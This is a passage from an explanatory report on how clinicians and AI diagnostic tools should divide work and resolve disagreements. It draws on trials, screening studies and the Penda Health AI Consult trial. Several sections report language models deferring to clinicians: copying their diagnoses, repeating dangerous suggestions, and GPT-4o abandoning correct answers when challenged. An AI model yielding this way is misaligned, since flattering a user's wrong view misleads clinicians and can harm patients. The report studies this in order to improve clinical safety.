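*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and clinician-first work using a customised version of GPT-4. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Physician graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written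 it, so the percentages below are shares of the available points, not of correct diagnoses.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and read its suggestions before answering. The 43 in the clinician-first group answered using their usual resources, such as UpToDate or Google. They then pasted in the case with their answers, read the AI's response, and kept or revised their answers.

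In both groups, the software could also produce a table of possible diagnoses, showing whether each came from the clinician, the AI or both, with a short critique giving the evidence for and against. The clinician could then question the AI about anything in the table. The AI-first group could choose whether to look at it, while the clinician-first group saw it straight after the AI's recommendations, except in the 10% of cases where the AI failed to display it.

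| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with usual resources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the AI | 82% |
| AI first, then the clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% in the paper's summary, 87% in its detailed results |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect gaps of about 10 points or more. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, and this difference was statistically significant. But this was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, so it needs confirming.

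The AI-first group was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds a case against 688, but this difference was not significant either. Six physicians in the clinician-first group had skipped steps in at least one case, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without them, the group averaged 723 seconds, which was significantly slower than the AI-first group, by 92 seconds. This is probably the better estimate of how much time it adds when clinicians answer first, although removing people from only one group weakens the comparison.

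Having clinicians answer first takes longer, but it provides a record of what the AI changed. After seeing the AI's view, clinician-first physicians improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12. Fourteen of the 43 physicians never discussed a case with the AI, yet all 14 changed their answers. An AI-first design cannot produce these figures because it doesn't record what clinicians would have decided alone.

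The 75% baseline comes from the clinician-first group's own initial answers, since the trial had no separate group without AI. Some of that group's improvement could therefore have come from taking a second look. Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow for the gains, because an earlier study with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But 32% of the physicians in that study were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in this trial, so experience may explain part of the difference.

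Neither group did better than the AI alone, though written cases, like exam questions, favour the AI.

### When answering first did not help

A clinician-first design ought to be most useful when the AI malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but scripted its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

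Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their classification. Schlicker and colleagues expected the clinician-first group to resist the AI's errors better.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. On those last ten, the clinician-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed any.

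The clinician-first group's initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. Participants could still tell normal sounds from abnormal ones, and they lost accuracy only after they saw the AI's answer. Participants using the AI never did better than both the AI alone and the clinician-first group's unaided answers. They did worse than the AI would have done alone on the first ten recordings, and worse than the unaided answers on the other thirty.

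Committing to an answer first probably failed here because it gives a clinician an opinion but no way to tell whether that opinion is better than the AI's. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the AI would be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so it makes sense to switch to its answer. But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, it is right in only 20% of disagreements, and switching does harm. The participants apparently got no feedback on their answers, so they had little reason to revise the 96% figure.

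The physicians' confidence in their initial answers had also fallen significantly by the third set of recordings, although those answers were no worse. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

The trial is much weaker evidence that committing first does harm. The difference between 52% and 65% is little more than one recording in ten, and each group had only 24 people. Comparing the published means and standard deviations gives a *p* value of about 0.09, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A test across all four sets found that the effect of order changed significantly as the AI got worse, but the two groups did not differ overall.

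For the last ten recordings, Schlicker and colleagues also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so nobody can separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's errors. Every participant saw the four levels of reliability in the same order, and the AI's reliability fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, far more abruptly than in most real failures. In a clinic, participants would also have had a patient to examine and other results to consult.

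A hospital could still have used the clinician-first answers to catch the problem. Under the same assumptions, a participant would disagree with the AI on about 26% of recordings in the first set, then 44%, 50% and 80% in the next three. People are unlikely to keep count of this while they work, but software could, and it could alert the hospital even if nobody had checked who was right. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect a failing system.

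### Warning the clinician about doubtful answers

Participants in the heart-sound trial had one overall figure for the AI's accuracy and no indication of which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific warning. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians trained in using AI, who could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each case. As in the group's earlier study of ChatGPT's advice to physicians, the researchers planted errors, this time serious ones in the advice for three of the cases.

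The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in the advice, and their average rating determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

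The physicians who saw these signals scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three cases with flawed advice was about 15 points. In the earlier trial, flawed advice in the same proportion of cases lowered scores by 14 points on average, so the signals may recover roughly half the loss, although the physicians and the version of ChatGPT were different.

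The signals take the clinician almost no extra time, which makes them attractive for AI-first work, but it is less clear how well they would perform outside the trial. Errors inserted by researchers may be easier for other models to spot than a model's own mistakes, because models may share the same gaps in knowledge. GPT-5.1 produced the advice and was also one of the three models that rated it. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

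### When the clinician's view steers the AI

A clinician-first design can keep the clinician's opinion independent but let it influence the AI's. In Everett's trial, the clinician-first group gave the AI the case and their own answers in one message. The AI had instructions to analyse the case by itself before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues compared 29 AI analyses from each group with the answers of clinicians who had worked on the same cases. The AI's list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them and in 3% when it had not.

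Agreement between the clinician and the AI is reassuring only if their opinions are independent. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the clinician is right 75% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, with unrelated errors. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time, and the AI disagrees with 85% of the clinician's errors. If the AI instead copies the clinician's answer in half of all cases, they are right only about 83% of the time when they agree, and the AI disagrees with fewer than half of the clinician's errors. The clinician would see more agreement and probably feel more confident.

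*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked from the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and was told to do its own analysis anyway. One list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. A misleading list omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly choose, some of them dangerous.

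With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the list contained the answer. With the misleading list, they included it an average of 5.4 points less often, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The effect varied widely by model. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

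The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Each model worked through every case 20 times. Of the steps that expert clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, the models on average repeated 32% in at least one run, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. A hospital could therefore run each case several times and keep only the recommendations that appear in most runs. In the study, this rule kept about 73% of the expert's helpful steps and lost the rest.

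Arguing with the AI did not reliably show who was right, because GPT-4o nearly always gave way and GPT-5 with extended reasoning usually kept its answer, whether or not the clinician was correct. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. It also accepted every correction when it was wrong. GPT-5 gave up a correct answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

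Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask a model that tends to agree with them for its answer before sharing their own, and treat a model that tends to keep its own answer as a separate second opinion. They found that telling the AI that the clinician was unsure recovered most of the accuracy lost to misleading lists in the three models they tested, without losing the benefit of expert lists. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. No real clinicians took part, so the study shows how the models respond but not what a physician would do next.

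The simplest remedy is for the software to collect the clinician's answer first, send the AI only the case, and show the two answers together once both are final. This keeps the AI from copying the clinician's answer.

### Hiding the first reader's opinion

Breast screening programmes faced the same question with two human readers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. At some centres but not others, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second, a practice known as blinding. All centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

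When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time if blinded to that decision and 74.7% if not. When the first reader saw no reason to recall her, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether blinded or not. The second readers seem to have been influenced by the first reader's opinion only when it favored recall.

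| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |

Blinding second readers was associated with about two more disagreements and two fewer recalls per 1,000 women, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Cooper and colleagues think some unblinded second readers copied the first reader's recall decision, so the case skipped the arbitration that might have reversed it.

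The centres chose for themselves whether to blind the second reader, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they gave their opinions first and could not have been influenced by the second reader's. But recall was also lower with blinding in the six centres that used both methods.

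The effect of blinding depends on how a screening programme handles disagreements between readers. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which the programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Blinding raised sensitivity from 76% to 83% and false positive recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women screened. With arbitration, as in England, blinding reduced unnecessary recalls.

Letting second readers choose whether to see the first opinion gives less independence than keeping them blinded. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023), de Vries, Staff and colleagues examined 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland, where second readers started out blinded but could look at the first opinion if they wished. Measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, second readers agreed more with colleagues who had more experience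 than they did. This suggests that some looked at the first opinion and deferred to it.

The Scottish researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but they did not count cancers that appeared between screenings. Higher agreement did reduce the third reader's work. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. A manager who looked only at workload could therefore think a pair was more efficient when one reader was deferring to the other.

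De Vries and colleagues expect that seeing an AI's opinion will influence readers too, as it did in Dratsch's experiment. They also suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing a colleague's opinion, so blinding is not always better for training.

### Choosing the order

Having the AI give the first opinion suits tasks where the hospital's own data show that the AI is more accurate than its clinicians, and where the reviewer can quickly check an answer against something independent, such as the image or a laboratory result. It also suits emergencies, because a sepsis alert is much less useful if it has to wait for a clinician's unaided assessment. Reviewers may not notice when the AI gets worse, so the hospital needs another way to detect this.

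The clinician should give the first opinion when they know something the AI does not, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter. This order is also better when a new system's reliability is uncertain, or when clinicians need to practise reaching a diagnosis unaided. Clinicians who go first need a way to settle disagreements with the AI other than deciding whom to trust, such as repeating a test or examining the patient again. The heart-sound trial suggests that without one, they may give up correct answers.

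Tools that comment on a clinician's plan, such as Penda's AI Consult, need special care because they have to read the plan before commenting. Their developers could have the model write and save its own plan from the history and test results before comparing it with the clinician's.

Having the clinician and the AI answer separately is worth the extra time when a missed condition would be serious, the question has a clear yes-or-no answer, and the hospital can pay someone to resolve disagreements. Screening programmes meet all these conditions, but a small clinic with one doctor on duty usually doesn't.

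A hospital can also use both orders. If it handles 1,000 cases a month, it could have clinicians commit first on a random 100 and let the AI go first on the rest. At the 92 extra seconds a case measured in Everett's trial, this would add about two and a half hours of work a month. The hospital could then track how often its clinicians and its AI disagree when the clinicians have not seen the AI's answer.

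## What to do when the clinician and the AI disagree

A clinician and an AI system will sometimes disagree, regardless of which answers first. Without an agreed procedure for resolving the disagreement, what happens to the patient depends on the clinician's temperament, because a confident clinician dismisses the AI and an anxious one defers to it.

### A procedure for settling a disagreement

A hospital can ask its clinicians to take five steps:

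1. Check the information the AI used.
2. Identify what the disagreement is about.
3. Look for new evidence.
4. Ask a colleague if a wrong decision could do serious harm.
5. Decide, and record the reason.

The first step is to check what information the AI had, because this is quick and may end the disagreement. AI Consult, the tool used at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, receives only what the clinician has typed. In testing, Korom and colleagues found that when a clinician acknowledged an alert about one part of the record, the software immediately evaluated the next part, even if the clinician was still writing it. This caused a series of alerts that made no clinical sense, and Penda had to change the software.

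The error can also be in a test result. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes Shared CAIRE, a British project in which 21 hospital doctors held mock consultations with actors, using a simulated AI tool whose output the researchers had written in advance. In one case the tool recommended insulin for a pregnant woman with abnormal blood sugar, and a doctor objected that the original test had been done wrongly. A clinician who finds an error like this should correct it and run the AI again.

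If the information is sound, the clinician needs to know what kind of disagreement remains. Two of the examples below come from Shared CAIRE, and the other two are invented.

| What they disagree about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A finding | The AI marks a clot on a lung scan, and the radiologist sees a blurred vessel | A clearer image or a different test |
| The weight of a finding | A woman has a vertical scar from an earlier birth at 26 weeks. The AI suggests a vaginal birth, and the doctor thinks the scar rules it out | A guideline or a specialist |
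| The treatment threshold | Both put the chance of a clot at 7%, but only one would treat it | Comparing the harm of treating with the harm of waiting |
| The patient's wishes | A woman wants a caesarean after a traumatic birth, which the AI has not considered | A conversation with the patient |

Only the first two are about who is right on the medical facts, and data on the AI's accuracy cannot settle the last. Some disagreement among doctors is also normal. When independent clinicians read transcripts of the Shared CAIRE consultations, they agreed with the outcome 73% of the time.

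New evidence should come from a source that neither the clinician nor the AI has used. Having the same person look at the same image again adds little. Challenging a language model's answer also adds little, since some models change their answers after any objection and others after almost none. For a suspected lung clot, an ultrasound of the leg veins is more useful because many of these clots start there. If waiting is dangerous, the clinician can take a step that is easy to reverse, such as giving a first dose of blood thinner to a patient with a low risk of bleeding.

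A colleague should review the case before learning what the clinician or the AI concluded, as a blinded second reader does in breast screening. But some clinicians have no one to ask. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the 2026 *Nature Medicine* report of the AI Consult trial, notes that primary care clinicians in Kenya often face complex decisions without access to a senior colleague. Clinics in this position need a telephone line to a doctor elsewhere, or a list of disagreements that always lead to a referral.

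### How far a disagreement should change the clinician's mind

A clinician can treat the AI's answer like a test result, which raises or lowers the estimated probability of a condition. In this hypothetical example, a patient has a 10% chance of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, before anyone looks at the scan. The AI has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86, and the clinician's are 0.90 and 0.95. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites the AI's figures, which are pooled results for this kind of software. The clinician's figures are invented.

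The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of a clot divided by the chance of no clot:

> odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the result is in patients with a clot than in patients without one.

1. Before the scan, the odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11.
2. The AI flags 88% of patients with a clot and 14% of those without. The ratio is 6.3, so the odds rise to 0.70, a probability of about 41%.
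3. The clinician finds no clot. This happens with 10% of patients who have one and 95% of those who do not. The ratio is 0.105, so the odds fall to 0.074, a probability of about 7%.

Whether 7% is low enough to send the patient home depends on the treatment threshold. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it, so treatment saves roughly 20 lives per 100 patients with a clot. If treating 100 patients without a clot does harm equal to two deaths, treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 20), or about 9%. At 7%, the patient is just below that threshold, so one more test could easily change the decision. If the clots that only the AI finds are small and treating them saves 5 lives per 100 patients, the threshold rises to about 29%.

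The 7% figure is right only if the clinician's errors are independent of the AI's. The next table compares that case with one in which the clinician and the AI often make the same mistakes. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a clot. The AI misses 12 of these, and in the last column the clinician misses 7 of the same 12. The clinician also wrongly sees a clot in 45 patients, 30 of whom the AI also wrongly flagged.

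| AI | Clinician | Chance of a clot if errors are independent | Chance of a clot if they share many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a clot | Sees a clot | 93% | 74% |
| Flags a clot | Sees none | 7% | 3% |
| No flag | Sees a clot | 22% | 25% |
| No flag | Sees none | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Agreement is less reassuring in the last column, where the clinician and the AI tend to miss the same clots, just as it is when an AI copies the clinician. A flag raised only by the AI is also less worrying there, because the clinician will rarely miss a clot that the AI has found.

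The opposite pattern is more dangerous. If the AI is good at finding small clots and the clinician finds only 70% of them, the same disagreement leaves an 18% chance of a clot, above the 9% threshold. Clinicians therefore need to know how well they detect the kind of finding the AI has flagged, because their overall accuracy may mislead them.

The AI's record matters just as much. An AI with a specificity of 0.86 would flag about 21% of these scans, but the product that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied flagged only 10.7%. If the radiologists' final diagnoses were right, its specificity was about 98%. This estimate is probably too high, since the radiologists had seen the AI's output. At that specificity, a flag would raise the probability from 10% to more than 80%, and the same negative reading would lower it only to about a third. Still, a clinician who overrides a very specific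 AI needs stronger evidence than one who overrides an AI that often raises false alarms.

### Choosing a default

When the procedure leaves the disagreement unresolved, a default rule determines the decision. The constructed example shows how three common candidates would perform. It assumes that errors are independent, that a third reader is as accurate as the clinician, and that everyone the rule classifies as having a clot is treated.

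| Default | Patients with a clot treated (of 100) | Patients without a clot treated (of 900) | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician prevails | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| The safer option prevails (treat if either finds a clot) | 99 | 165 | 0 |
| A third reader decides | 97 | 14 | 178 |

Clinicians and patients tend to favour the first rule. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine records to rule out disease of the heart's arteries. Ten cardiologists and 11 patients thought the clinician should remain fully responsible for the decision. It is hard to hold clinicians responsible for a decision they cannot make, and they may also know things that are missing from the record.

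Drogt and colleagues warn, however, that confirmation bias can be as dangerous as automation bias. In the interviews, cardiologists said they would trust the algorithm if it matched their intuition, and some saw no need for it when they were already certain about a patient's risk. That certainty may be misplaced when the patient is a woman, because women's heart symptoms can differ from men's. One woman described receiving about five diagnoses and having three hospital stays of a week each that ended without an answer. An algorithm designed to correct this kind of error can't do so if the clinician always prevails. The interviews, held in 2020 and 2021, covered expected use, so they show what people wanted from the rule, not how it worked.

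Choosing the safer option works well when one option is clearly less harmful, such as repeating a blood test. It fails when both options carry risks. In the example, this rule results in treatment for nine more patients with clots than the clinician would treat alone, but it also exposes 120 more people who don't need blood thinners to the risk of dangerous bleeding. For the dialysis patient in Nevada, the protocol's cautious response to a sepsis alert was the more dangerous option.

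A mandatory third opinion does best in the table, but it needs a third reader for almost one patient in five. The workload may be much smaller in practice. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists and the AI differed on 3.3% of scans. At that rate, 1,200 scans a month would produce about 40 disagreements, which would take less than seven hours to review at 10 minutes each. The rule fails at night in a small clinic, in an emergency, and when the third reader simply sides with a colleague.

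A hospital could require a third reader for disputed findings where an error would be serious, and use the safer option while waiting for that reader. For other disagreements, it could let the clinician decide together with the patient.

### Whether an AI can be a disagreeing peer

Philosophers have long argued about what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone with the same evidence and an equal ability to judge it. Some think both sides should move towards each other's view, since neither has a reason to favour their own. Others think a person who reasoned well can hold firm.

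In the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel discussed the difficulties of treating an AI that gives second opinions as a peer, and worried about who would be responsible for the result. Under their proposed "rule of disagreement", a physician may go ahead if the AI confirms the diagnosis but should ask another physician if it does not. In a later paper with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, they warned that disagreement with an AI can shift the burden of proof onto the physician.

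There are strong reasons not to treat the AI as the clinician's peer. It has not examined the patient, so it rarely has the same evidence, and it can't take responsibility for a mistake. But a colleague's opinion deserves attention mainly because the colleague is usually right, and a hospital can measure an AI's accuracy more easily than a colleague's.

Much of what a clinician should do about a disagreement doesn't depend on whether the AI counts as a peer. A blood test isn't a peer, but its result still changes the probability of disease, and the lung clot calculation uses the AI's flag in the same way. Peer status matters more for deciding who should get an explanation. A physician who overrules a colleague normally explains why to that colleague, whereas one who overrules an AI should explain why to the patient and to anyone who later reviews the case.

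A weakness of the rule of disagreement is that it treats agreement as settling the question. Karin Jongsma, who also worked on the Dutch cardiology study, and Martin Sand replied that a physician has just as much to justify when the AI agrees. The constructed example supports them. If the clinician and the AI share many errors, 7 of the 100 clots are in patients both cleared, and only 3 are in patients the AI flagged and the clinician cleared. A hospital that sends every disagreement to a second physician would still miss those seven, so it also needs to check a sample of the agreements.

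### Whether clinicians override for good reasons

The 9,691-patient randomised trial of AI Consult provides the most direct evidence on how good clinicians' overrides are. Its clinicians were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 49.4% of the advice definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so. They considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the rest. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officers' responses unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

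The officers did not fully follow 805 alerts. The panel found only 284 of all 1,000 responses justified, so at least 521 of the 805 partial or complete refusals (about 65%) were unjustified. With advice of this quality, clinicians do worse by ignoring red alerts than by following them. Penda could reasonably expect them to follow a red alert unless they can give a reason not to.

The panel's verdict has limits. The physicians judged written records, which may have omitted an officer's good reason for a decision, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. Reading the AI's advice may also have influenced them. In Korom and colleagues' earlier study at Penda, pairs of doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa), was between 0.22 and 0.29.

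Few patients were measurably harmed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Many patients had infections that often clear up within the 14 days of follow-up whatever the treatment. An unjustified override may therefore do no harm in most visits and serious harm in a few.

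Korom and colleagues' study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, shows which alerts deserve the most attention. The software also ran for clinicians who could not see its alerts, so the researchers could compare final alerts with independent doctors' ratings of the visits in both groups.

| Subject of the final alert | Visits with an error if it was red | Visits with an error if it was green |
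|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 33.6% |

Clinician errors were more likely when a red alert concerned treatment or diagnosis, but not when it concerned tests. A third of visits with a green mark for treatment still contained a treatment error. A hospital could use a table like this to decide which alerts require a written reason for an override.

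Clinicians heeded the alerts more after Penda actively encouraged them to. At first, clinicians with the tool finished 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, almost as many as those without it. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases where an alert had helped, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, while it stayed at 40% without the tool. The share that triggered a red alert at all also fell, from 45% to 35%, so some clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes.

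This method can put clinicians under pressure to clear red alerts, so they may follow the few that are unsafe, or edit the note without changing the treatment. The clinicians with the most unresolved alerts improved at first and then slipped back. Korom and colleagues think they may have stopped engaging with the tool. Reviewing a sample of resolved alerts each month, as well as the unresolved ones, would reveal both problems.

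### Learning or automation bias

If clinicians override an AI less often over time, they may be learning when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found such a decline in overrides at a large US academic health system, which introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. They examined 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism read by 389 radiologists, including 62,915 scans from after the tool was introduced. When the tool found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and highlighted the suspicious area.

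Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected about 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI had cleared, and this rate hardly changed.

Radiologists may have overridden the AI less often over time because they followed up on flagged patients and learned that it was usually right. They may instead have grown used to the flags and stopped looking closely, which is automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add a third possibility, that hospitals encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and legal risk. The override rate would fall in all three cases, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

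Other figures in the study give only hints:

- **Diagnoses.** Accepting 18 more flags in every 100 should have produced about two more clot diagnoses per 100 scans. The overall rate stayed at about 10%. Perhaps the flags themselves changed, although monthly rates varied enough to hide a rise of that size.
- **Attention to the alert.** Radiologists who hovered over about 26% of the AI's alerts with the mouse agreed with 91% of its flags. Those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Some radiologists seem to reject flags without looking and others after a careful look.
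- **Differences between radiologists.** By the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected almost no flags, but the most sceptical 5% rejected about half. Many read so few scans that they saw only about seven flags a year, so chance explains part of this spread.
- **Follow-up scans.** Some patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not see, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The treatment may have cleared the clot, or there may never have been one.

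Death rates were roughly the same before and after the AI was introduced. This is mildly reassuring about the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how well radiologists handled disagreements, because disagreements were rare.

To find out whether radiologists who accept more of the AI's flags are learning or have stopped checking, a hospital could have experts reread a random sample of flagged scans each year without seeing the AI's result or the original diagnosis. If the radiologists are learning, most of the flags they newly accept will turn out to be real clots. If they have stopped checking, a growing share of the accepted flags will be false.

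### Giving way against one's own judgement

Besides automation bias, Lawton and colleagues describe what they call algorithmic deference, in which a clinician thinks the AI's recommendation is not the best choice but follows it anyway, perhaps for protection if something goes wrong.

Doctors in the Shared CAIRE consultations described feeling influenced by the AI's answer. When the AI suggested a vaginal birth despite the woman's scar, one doctor said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." Another felt under pressure to start insulin but would have been more comfortable continuing with changes to the patient's diet and exercise. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, 54% said they would be confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with, though that confidence may not last through a real consultation.

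The project was small and relied on interviews with doctors after they had used an unfamiliar tool. It did not count how many gave up a decision they believed in. Lawton and colleagues also cite research in which jurors considered it more reasonable for a doctor to accept unusual AI advice than to reject it, so fear of blame is a plausible reason for doctors to give up such decisions. Who is responsible after an override depends on the law and hospital policy.

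Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools provide information, such as the risk of complications, but no recommendation until the law on faulty AI products changes. The doctors generally preferred this version, but one who used it still felt guilty and exposed when the output conflicted with their own view. Leaving out recommendations could also deprive patients of the benefit of good advice, as the correct alerts at Penda suggest.

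Lawton and colleagues also want policies to state that an AI is not a "senior colleague" and that clinicians are not expected to defer to it. This would help doctors who defer too easily, but not the clinical officers in Kenya who set aside sound advice. Under a better policy, clinicians who follow an AI recommendation against their own first opinion would record what changed their mind, just as those who override one record why.

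Clinicians told the actors about the AI in fewer than a quarter of the Shared CAIRE consultations. A member of the project's patient panel said that if a machine contradicted their doctor, they would lose confidence in both. Clinicians don't have to tell patients about every disagreement with the AI, but if the disagreement is about the patient's wishes, the patient has to hear both options, regardless of which one the AI suggested.

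### Asking a second AI

A hospital might want to use a second AI to break ties because it is quicker and cheaper than a third reader. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first AI.

In the lung clot example, the AI has flagged a clot, the clinician sees none and the probability is about 7%. A second AI with the same accuracy now flags the scan too. The result depends on how independent it is:

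| Second AI's relation to the first | Chance of a clot if it also flags one | Chance of a clot if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 32% | 1% |
| Copies the first answer half of the time | 11% | 1% |
| Always copies the first answer | 7% | Never happens |

A second AI that agrees with the first may add little, because two systems trained on similar data can be wrong for the same reason. A clinician should therefore not count two AIs against one human as a majority. A second AI that disagrees is more informative, because it shows that not every AI would flag the case.

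A single language model can also produce several opinions. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 190 difficult published cases. Each model wrote separate opinions as several kinds of specialist, then combined them into one report. The combined reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five shared criteria, with the largest gains in setting priorities, factual grounding and coherent reasoning. Because the same model played every specialist, these gains show the value of revising an answer, not of an independent check.

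Bokov and colleagues also cite research in which systems of several AI agents were only moderately more accurate than a single model, although they processed more than ten times as much text. In other work they cite, pressure to reach a consensus suppressed a correct minority view. If a hospital uses several AIs, the clinician should see each one's original answer as well as the answer they agreed on.

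A second AI is most likely to make independent errors if it comes from a different developer and uses different information, such as blood results instead of the scan. A hospital can test this on 1,000 past cases with known answers. If each AI is wrong on 100 cases and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10. If they are both wrong on 50, the second AI can catch at most half of the first one's errors. The hospital can compare its AI with its clinicians in the same way, using cases where the clinicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, to learn how strongly agreement between them suggests that an answer is right.

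## What to do when human reviewers disagree with each other

When a hospital sends a disputed case to another clinician, the two clinicians may disagree, so the hospital needs a rule for resolving this. The right rule depends on why they disagree. A short conversation can resolve a disagreement caused by a slip, but not one caused by a missing scan.

Doctors often disagree about the same material, with or without AI. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, in which concordance was 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous).

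### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | How to test for it | What settles it |
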